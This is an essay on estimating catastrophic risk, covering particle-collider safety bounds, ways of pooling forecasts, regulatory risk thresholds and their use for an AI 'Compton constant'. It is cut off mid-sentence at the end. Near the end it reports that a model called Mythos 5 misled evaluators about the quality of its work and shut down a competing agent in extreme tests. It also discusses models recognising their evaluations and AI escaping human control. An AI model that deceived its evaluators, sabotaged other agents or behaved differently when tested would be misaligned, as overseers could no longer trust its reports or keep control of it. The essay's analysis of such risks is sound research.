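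The check works less well for strangelets. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. The bound therefore depends on assumptions about an object nobody has seen. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made a separate calculation in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They used the rate at which stars explode, since a strangelet swept into a new star could destroy it.

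In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The table follows his method.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
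| Rate of exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent doubted that anyone would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. Kent noted that these are bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. He objected that physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance by themselves. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their main bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63 per cent.

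The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how this had happened. If N is the number of times that nature has repeated the RHIC programme on the Moon, and p is the chance that one such programme makes a dangerous strangelet, then

$$P(\text{Moon survives}) = e^{-Np}$$

On the cautious assumptions of that version, N was about 10,000. If RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero, so the Moon's existence all but rules out that case. But if p is one in 10,000, the Moon had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its existence is little evidence against a risk that small. The published bounds all set Np at 1. For 95 per cent confidence it should be about 3, as in the 3/n rule for test runs without a failure, so the bounds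 should be about three times as high.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring remarks, reduced their bounds about tenfold by refining the calculation, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments, based partly on the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

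Ord and colleagues made a different criticism, which applies even if the bound is correct. The argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of being mistaken, the chance of a flaw in the argument is 0.3 per cent, about 150,000 times the bound itself. They then considered CERN's much larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

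Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that the strange assumptions needed to invalidate the evidence from the Moon would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Most things defended by bad safety arguments are safe anyway. The second term in the formula could therefore be very small, though it is hard to say how small.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues (2008) gave no probability of disaster. Four of the five worked at CERN. The group calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument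 is reliable enough to justify a total probability that low.

The LHC physicists had a better defence against error because they made three arguments, each covering the failure of the one before. Microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays should carry an electric charge, and would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago. If they neither evaporated nor carried a charge, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. That chance is higher if the arguments share an assumption, just as the two reactor pumps in one room could fail together.

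### What survivors can learn from surviving

The 100,000 repetitions on Earth are weaker evidence than they look. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), published twenty years before Tegmark proposed the Compton constant, explained that even if such collisions destroyed most planets, everyone able to count the collisions would be living on a planet that had escaped. On this reasoning, the world's survival of Trinity is no evidence that the risk was low, since nobody would have lived to record a catastrophe. The Sun's survival is uninformative for the same reason, but the survival of distant stars is useful evidence because people would still be here to notice if they were missing.

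A collapse of empty space is harder, because it would arrive at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that such disasters destroy each region of space at a constant average rate of one every τ years. The share of regions still intact after a time t is then e^(−t/τ), and if f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, the dates that observers find for their own planets follow

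$$f_{\text{observed}}(t) \propto f(t)\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, which rules out a τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom rounded this to a limit of one disaster per billion years. They then assumed that such disasters happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as colliders cause them, which gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders.

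Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that Tegmark and Bostrom's argument contained "a fundamental error". The exponential includes disasters from before the planet existed, but an asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed. A planet's chance of lasting its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms, so when it formed is not evidence about the rate. He seems right about asteroids and strangelets. But a collapse of empty space would also destroy the place where a planet would later form, and that is the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most need the argument. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, which is only 10 on cautious assumptions. That would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰.

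Mistakes turned up throughout this small literature, including in the critics' work. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and others for finding loopholes in their first version. Kent's own paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, which he corrected only in 2015. Ord and colleagues' paper about error gave an explanation of Castle Bravo that now appears to be wrong. These cases suggest that published risk arguments contain mistakes much more often than one time in 1,000, even if few of the mistakes matter. They don't suggest that colliders are dangerous.

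### Large estimates can move either way

The collider physicists were defending numbers close to zero, so almost any flaw would have pushed the risk up. In AI, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Rearranging the formula shows what a flaw does to a larger number:

$$P(X) - P(X \mid A) = P(\text{not } A)\,\bigl[P(X \mid \text{not } A) - P(X \mid A)\bigr]$$

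The correction moves the estimate towards the risk a reader would assign without the argument. Suppose a reader of Carlsmith's report thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument behind his 5 per cent estimate is flawed. If she would put the risk at 20 per cent without the argument, her total is 9.5 per cent. If she would put it at 1 per cent, her total is 3.8 per cent. Tegmark's 90 per cent falls to 69 per cent if she gives his argument the same chance of a flaw and would put the risk at 20 per cent without it.

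Ord and colleagues say that correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly matters for moderate estimates, and might move 10 per cent to 10.001. That is true only if flaws are rare. If an argument gives 10 per cent and has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total probability lies between 9.99 and 10.09 per cent. With an even chance of a flaw, it could be anything from 5 to 55 per cent.

Giving the extrapolation from games between AI models to a superintelligence an even chance of holding doesn't seem too harsh. It assumes that a single rating captures a model's ability, that the trends are straight lines and that the links are independent, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. A reader who takes all this into account will reach an estimate that depends about equally on her prior beliefs and on the game results.

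When an estimate is very small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a company claims a Compton constant of three in a million. If its argument has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and the AI would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping if the argument failed, the real figure is about one in 1,000. Collider physicists could support their case with observations of the sky, but there is no natural record of superintelligences. Tegmark and Bostrom also note that their bound does not in general cover disasters that only become possible with a new technology.

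The company could still appoint a devil's advocate, as Kent recommended in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. But two teams that both assume an AI behaves the same way in use as in tests will share that flaw, even if they work independently.

Observer selection is less of a problem for estimating AI risk than it might seem. Nobody would survive to record human extinction, so its absence from history is little evidence that the risk is low. But people could survive a loss of control over AI and notice it, so the absence of such an event is some evidence that the risk of one is low.

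### Four forecasters and one number

The formula is also a way of combining estimates, because it averages what different arguments imply, weighted by the chance that each is right. Suppose that four forecasters give the probability of the same catastrophe over the same period as 0.01, 1, 10 and 90 per cent. The arithmetic mean adds the four and divides by four. The other common rule works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that 90 per cent becomes 9 to 1. It multiplies the n forecasters' odds together and takes the n-th root:

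$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean of the odds. The results are far apart.

| Rule | All four | Without the 90% | With 0.01% changed to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 3.7% | 25% |
| Median | 5.5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the four forecasters is right about how the world works and nobody can tell which. There is then a one in four chance that the risk is 90 per cent, which alone adds 22.5 percentage points to the total. Someone who gave that forecaster only a 5 per cent chance of being right would still have to put the risk at 4.5 per cent or more. Ord and colleagues applied this rule to their own paper. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in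 a million, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The drawback of the arithmetic mean is that the most alarmed forecaster nearly determines the answer, while a sceptic who moves from one in 10,000 to one in a million changes nothing visible. That move noticeably lowers the geometric mean. If the forecasters all learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles as well. The arithmetic mean, with equal weights, rises only from 25 to 29 per cent, although doubling the odds of the 25 per cent would give 40. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should also shift towards whoever found the new evidence less surprising, which would bring the result to 40.

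A more serious problem with the geometric mean is that it gives tiny numbers so much weight. A single answer of zero makes the result zero unless another answer is 100%, and zero was a common answer in one survey of the public. Allowing for a possible flaw should raise tiny estimates in particular, so anyone using this rule ought to correct each estimate for error first.

Both rules can fail when forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 10 per cent. Each then learns a fact, unrelated to the other's, that triples the odds and raises their estimate to 25 per cent. Either mean gives 25 per cent, but someone who knew both facts would triple the odds twice and reach 50 per cent.

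The choice of rule also matters for real estimates. In the forecasting tournament's follow-up, the two groups gave 20 and 0.12 per cent. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7 per cent.

One could instead report all four estimates without combining them. None of the forecasters believes the arithmetic mean of 25 per cent or the geometric mean of 3 per cent, and a reader who sees every estimate can tell that one person accounts for most of the arithmetic mean, and can apply her own weights. But an official with a limit of, say, 10 per cent has to decide whether the risk is above it. The arithmetic mean is above the limit and the geometric mean is below it, so whoever chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can choose the decision. If the official has only the separate estimates, she will probably follow the forecaster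 she trusts most, which gives that person all the weight.

It seems best to choose the pooling rule before collecting estimates, and to publish every estimate. When forecasters disagree mainly about what kind of world they live in, as the two groups in the follow-up seem to, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, with weights that people can see and dispute.

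## Deciding how low the probability must be

An official who has pooled the forecasts still needs to compare the result with a risk threshold, a level of risk fixed in advance above which an activity must not go ahead. Engels and colleagues want a number for AI partly because other dangerous technologies already have such limits. They give two American examples, though they don't describe either quite accurately: aircraft must have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and reactors must have a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year.

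### What reactor and aircraft regulators ask for

The reactor figure is a goal. Such goals are for general use and do not decide whether a particular plant gets a licence. According to a paper from the NRC (1997), the commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals contained no number for core damage. One commissioner suggested adding 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the NRC's advisory committee proposed the same figure in May 1987 as a subsidiary objective. In 1996 the committee was still asking the NRC to make it a fundamental goal. Engels and colleagues cite the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), which is a proposed revision of the policy.

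Core damage is also not yet a catastrophe, because the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. The policy statement suggested studying a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release into the environment, which is a hundred times stricter. The NRC (1998) reports, however, that its staff had trouble turning this into a guideline. A superintelligence that has permanently escaped is more like a large release than like core damage.

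The aircraft figure is further off. Engels and colleagues cite *Aviation Safety* (2023), a progress report from the Federal Aviation Administration. The closest number in it is a target of no more than 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft. This target is for the agency's own performance, and it counts accidents rather than deaths. The target for airlines was 4.9 deaths per 100 million people on board.

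The certification rule for airliners requires any catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets this as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. Adding up every possible catastrophic fault was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

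$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

This is 10,000 times stricter than the general aviation target of 10⁻⁵, but it covers one fault in one aircraft's systems, while that target covers fatal accidents from all causes, including pilot error.

| Event | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at a US reactor | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | subsidiary goal |
| Large release from a US reactor | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | proposed for study |
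| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | certification guidance |
| Fatal accident in US general aviation | 0.94 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | performance target for 2023 |

Flight testing could not confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers have to estimate the probability from the aircraft's parts instead, and the FAA does not let them rely on that number alone. It will not accept a calculation below 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also generally requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. That requirement might be more useful for AI than the number, because a developer can check, without knowing how often safeguards break, whether one broken safeguard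 would let an AI escape.

### Copying a limit from another industry

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators mainly set limits in three ways: looking at the risks people accept in ordinary life (such as driving), copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry. Many use the same limit for any one person's risk of death, one in a million a year. But the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

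Applied to extinction, these limits give wildly different answers. If everyone dies together, each person's risk is the same as the risk of extinction, so the individual limit allows 10⁻⁶ a year. But suppose a regulator starts from the limit for 1,000 deaths and tightens it in proportion to the number killed. With 8.2 billion people alive, the limit becomes

$$L_{\text{extinction}} = L_{1{,}000} \times \frac{1{,}000}{8.2 \times 10^{9}}$$

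which is about 10⁻¹³ a year on the British figure and 10⁻¹⁸ on the Swiss one. No safety argument is reliable enough to support either number. Copying can therefore justify almost any limit, depending on what the regulator copies.

All these limits also assume that people will be around to investigate an accident. After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, engineers could change the other reactors, so each accident made the next one less likely. A regulator who accepts a core damage accident every 10,000 reactor-years accepts some loss and expects to learn from it. If the event would leave no survivors, the same probability of 10⁻⁴ a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of it happening within 10,000 years. According to NDTV, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of one AI company told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because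 it would get governments to regulate. That reasoning applies only to an accident that people survive.

Another problem with aviation's number is that a company can run many copies of an AI at once. If each of a million copies had a 10⁻⁹ chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, the first catastrophe would come after about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, on average.

### Counting expected deaths

A more direct method multiplies the probability by the number of people who would die, as Kent did for the particle collider. For a risk of extinction equal to the limit that Buck attributed to Compton,

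$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 8.2 \times 10^{9} = 24{,}600 \text{ expected deaths}$$

each time someone takes the risk. "Three in a million" sounds negligible, and 24,600 deaths does not. Turned round, the formula gives a limit. A society that would accept 1,000 expected deaths could allow a probability of about one in eight million.

This counts only people now alive. If a thousand times as many would otherwise live in the future, and their lives count equally, the loss is about 24.6 million lives and the limit must be roughly a thousand times stricter. People disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything, and data about AI will not settle that.

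The method is less strict than it looks if it also counts benefits. About 60 million people die every year. An AI that prevented 1 per cent of one year's deaths would save 600,000 lives. If only people now alive count, that benefit would outweigh an extinction risk of up to 73 in a million. A company could use this arithmetic to argue for accepting a risk 24 times Compton's limit.

Russell wants a far lower limit. In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he reasons that if a probability of one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, then extinction "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one in a billion". At those levels, expected deaths would be between 8 and 82 a year. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

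Russell's starting point is doubtful. One in ten million is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage, and Koch, reporting Russell's views in The New World, gives his figure as one in a million. If he had started from the NRC's actual goal, the same reasoning would have allowed an extinction risk of one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. He also makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is surprisingly little given that extinction would kill vastly more people.

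His conclusion about current systems also assumes, without saying so, a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The interview quotes company heads who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. He may have had something like that in mind, since 10 per cent spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year. If the 10 per cent applied to a single year, the risk would be at least ten million times his limit.

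But the exact limit hardly matters if every estimate is far above it. Even the sceptics in the forecasting tournament's follow-up put the probability at 0.12 per cent by 2100, which is roughly 1.5 in 100,000 a year, or about 1,500 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. A government that adopted his limit would not need to decide between the sceptics and the pessimists, because the risk would be too high to proceed on either group's estimate.

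### Growth against extinction

Russell's limit does not account for how much good AI might do. Economists ask how much risk those benefits would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has modelled AI as a choice between growth and existential risk. In his model, the risk worth taking depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, that each year of running it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people can switch it off for good whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Write c for consumption, with today's level as 1, and u(c) for the well-being in a year of life at that level. With growth g and risk δ, people who run the AI for T years can expect

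$$e^{-\delta T}\, u(e^{gT})$$

They should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk, which is when

$$g\, c\, u'(c) = \delta\, u(c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta} = 10$$

The ratio on the left is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose it is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods.

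| How extra consumption loses value | u(c) | Stop after | Consumption by then | Risk of extinction taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same well-being | 6 + ln c | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

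People in the first row would take a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Those in the second would stop before their consumption doubled. Both groups assume the same facts about AI and the same value of life today. If the risk were 2 per cent a year instead of 1, nobody in the table would take it, because the break-even risk is 10 per cent divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

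Longer life can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because additional years do not lose value as additional wealth does. By this reasoning, an AI that doubled everyone's remaining years at today's consumption would be worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

These figures are about a million times Russell's limit, and I do not expect many regulators to adopt them. The calculation compares using a risky AI now with never using AI. If ten years of safety research could cut a one-off risk from 10 per cent to 1, waiting would mean losing ten years of benefits but would raise the chance of having any future by nine percentage points. The calculation also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth.

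### When extinction is on one side of the scale

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects to this whole way of calculating. It argues that almost any sacrifice becomes tolerable when weighed against extinction. Someone who counts a trillion future people can turn an invented risk of one in a billion into 1,000 expected deaths, and then demand large sacrifices to prevent them. The article points out that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

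That is right, but severity does affect how low the probability has to be. The FAA allows minor failures up to about once in 1,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones only about once in a billion. The stricter limit doesn't imply that crashes are likely. Extinction also doesn't always outweigh everything else in the calculation. The people in the first row of the table above accepted a one in three chance of it. The harm becomes limitless only if someone counts enormous numbers of future people or treats extinction as infinitely bad, and both are open to dispute.

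A defender of the calculation can add that we should credit a safety measure only with the risk it removes. If a moratorium costs a trillion dollars and does not lower the probability of catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe is not a reason to adopt it.

The objection seems strongest against a tiny probability supported only by a story. It is weaker against estimates of several per cent, which would justify large costs even if only people now alive counted. The article's demand for extraordinary evidence would also apply to a company that claimed a risk below one in 100 million for a machine nobody had built before, since that claim would be extraordinary too.

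Some regulators already keep the cost of reducing risk from growing without limit by setting two thresholds. If the risk is above the higher one, the activity is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to make it safer. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's nuclear regulator sets the thresholds for the death of a member of the public at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per plant-year.

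### Thresholds for AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They were allowed to define these by what a model can do, and have mostly done so. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that capabilities are easier to test than a probability of harm, but that nobody knows how much risk a given capability threshold allows.

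One proposal is to use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a certain kind of attack, and the estimated risk is 0.002 per cent for a weak AI, 0.008 per cent for a better one and 0.05 per cent for the best. The company would need stronger safeguards before releasing the best one. Day to day, it would test only for the capability.

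Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that fixes the limit beforehand can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. If it uses the same unit for cyberattacks and bioweapons, it can also spend its safety budget where the risk is greatest. Their main worry is that the estimates are unreliable, and that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no single assessor can steer the total. They don't mention that assessors who each see only one step would have trouble noticing a cause that several steps share.

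For these reasons they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Exceeding a threshold might trigger further tests or a report to the board.

Russell's more recent proposal is harsher. According to Koch, Russell wants developers to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strict limit. The proposals differ mainly in what happens when nobody can estimate the risk. A company following Koessler and colleagues can still go ahead on other grounds, while under Russell's rule it can't go ahead at all. For most misuse risks, where harm is limited and there are records to learn from, Koessler and colleagues' rule seems better. For a permanent loss of control, it is hard to see why a developer should be allowed to go ahead without an estimate of the risk.

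### Accepting a risk for everyone

A patient can accept a dangerous operation because they run the risk and get the benefit. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one of the tests a regulator can use instead of a numerical limit. Applying this test to a risk of human extinction would mean asking 8.2 billion people, any one of whom could block the activity by refusing.

Unequal benefits make consent harder to assume. If a tenth of humanity received all the growth in the table above, the other nine-tenths would bear the risk without benefiting. The probability of catastrophe acceptable to them would be zero, which an average over everyone would hide.

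At present, companies make this decision through what they choose to build. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell accuses them of gambling with the future of the species while governments struggle to keep up. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. In developing its safety goals, for example, the NRC held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, took written comments, and then spent two years on an evaluation.

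But the NRC was setting limits for people near American reactors, covering individuals within a mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An American regulator who accepted a risk of extinction would be accepting it for the whole world, where about 96 per cent of people have no vote in the United States. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent them, though some of the governments signing it would not answer to their own people.

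### Dividing the limit among developers

Whoever sets a limit for the world then has to share it out, because five companies that each just meet it could together exceed it almost fivefold. If L is the total and p_i is the risk from company i, it is enough to require

$$p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n \le L$$

As with repeated trials, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the companies' individual chances, even if their failures share a cause. If five companies split Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year equally, each gets one in 500 million a year. Each company would then have to divide its share among its models and the ways each model could fail. The Concorde officials made a similar division using a plausible guess at the number of faults, but dividing by 100 would be arbitrary for a superintelligence.

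Equal shares also cause problems when the number of companies changes. If a sixth company joined the five, each existing company's share would shrink by a sixth. If one of the five split in two, the two new companies would together have two-thirds more than the original had. A regulator could auction the shares instead, but buyers and sellers would need a way to measure what they were trading.

The period the limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but note that some harms take longer to develop. If an AI released this year might escape three years from now, a yearly limit has to count that risk in the year of release. Otherwise, the company could take the same amount of risk again the next year, before anyone sees the result of the first release.

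A tempting alternative is to limit only the risk that each company adds to what its competitors are already creating. Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Suppose that ten companies each run an independent 10 per cent risk of ending human control. With nine of them at work, the risk is already 61 per cent, and the tenth adds only 3.9 percentage points:

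$$0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.039$$

The same is true of each of the ten. All of them would stay within a limit of 4 percentage points of added risk, even though the chance of losing control would be 65 per cent.

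## Publishing the figure and judging a published one

A regulator cannot enforce a limit on each company's risk without seeing the companies' estimates. Tegmark had both technical and political reasons for calling on AI companies in May 2025 to calculate the Compton constant. He told The Guardian that a consensus figure, calculated by several companies, would create the "political will" to agree on global safety rules.

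Tegmark's argument assumes that the companies will reach a high number. In the story behind the name, the number was low and the bomb test went ahead. If five companies all published three in a million, governments would probably feel less need for new rules. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the companies copied each other's method or waited to see what their rivals published. His plan works best if they reach high figures independently, because a company's warning about its own product is harder to dismiss than a campaigner's.

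### What developers publish instead

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a Compton constant. The blog post *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) made the same observation in July. The main safety documents Anthropic and OpenAI have issued since then state their conclusions in other ways.

Company heads do give percentages. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But this was his personal estimate, and it covered destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence.

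His company, Anthropic, rates the risk in words. Its current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also issues a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model. The table tracks its ratings of the risk from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
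|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | models in use in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "low", corrected to "very low" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | low |

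The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In its February report, Anthropic defined the event as actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding harm that people cause on purpose. All six ratings concern existing models, none of which is a superintelligence, so "low" does not answer Tegmark's question. Amodei could believe both his 25 per cent and his company's "low" without contradicting himself.

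In the June entry, the system card's summary mistakenly called the risk "low" while a later section called it "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the July wording from the Opus 5 system card. Three weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) attributes the change to models' behaviour in extreme tests, where Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the new rating.

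A reader can learn from these words that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. Institutions can give such words numerical meanings. The FAA uses "extremely improbable" for about one in a billion per flight hour, while the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10 per cent. Someone who read Anthropic's "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense would be much more worried than someone who took it to mean what the FAA means by "extremely improbable".

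Words also hide how an argument fits together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August rests on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims lie underneath it: two lines of evidence make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 35 per cent, and that a reader starts from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, she can multiply the odds:

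$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.018$$

This gives a probability of about 1.8 per cent, and "very unlikely" seems fair. But if all four depend on one assumption, such as the model not recognising its tests, together they may support a probability not much lower than 20 per cent. Anthropic lists such recognition among the limitations of its assessment. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, it was blunter with investors in its draft prospectus, where it called models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

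*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post by an outside reader on the forum LessWrong, tries to rebuild the whole argument. It splits the risk by type of misalignment and treats each type as a product of three factors. It rates most factors with words from Anthropic's report, such as "low" or "somewhat low", and marks one "not mentioned". These ratings can't be multiplied into a probability, but the breakdown shows where an estimate is missing.

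Anthropic also asks others to check its work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

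### Safety cases and shared limits

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

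According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines have a second person write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November.

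A safety case need not contain a probability, but its readers can see which step to challenge, which they can't do with a bare percentage. Under the guidelines, however, OpenAI shares its safety cases with internal oversight bodies and auditors, and promises the public only the findings of investigations into serious incidents. That would not produce the public comparison between companies that Tegmark wants.

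OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 comes closer to his political aim. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

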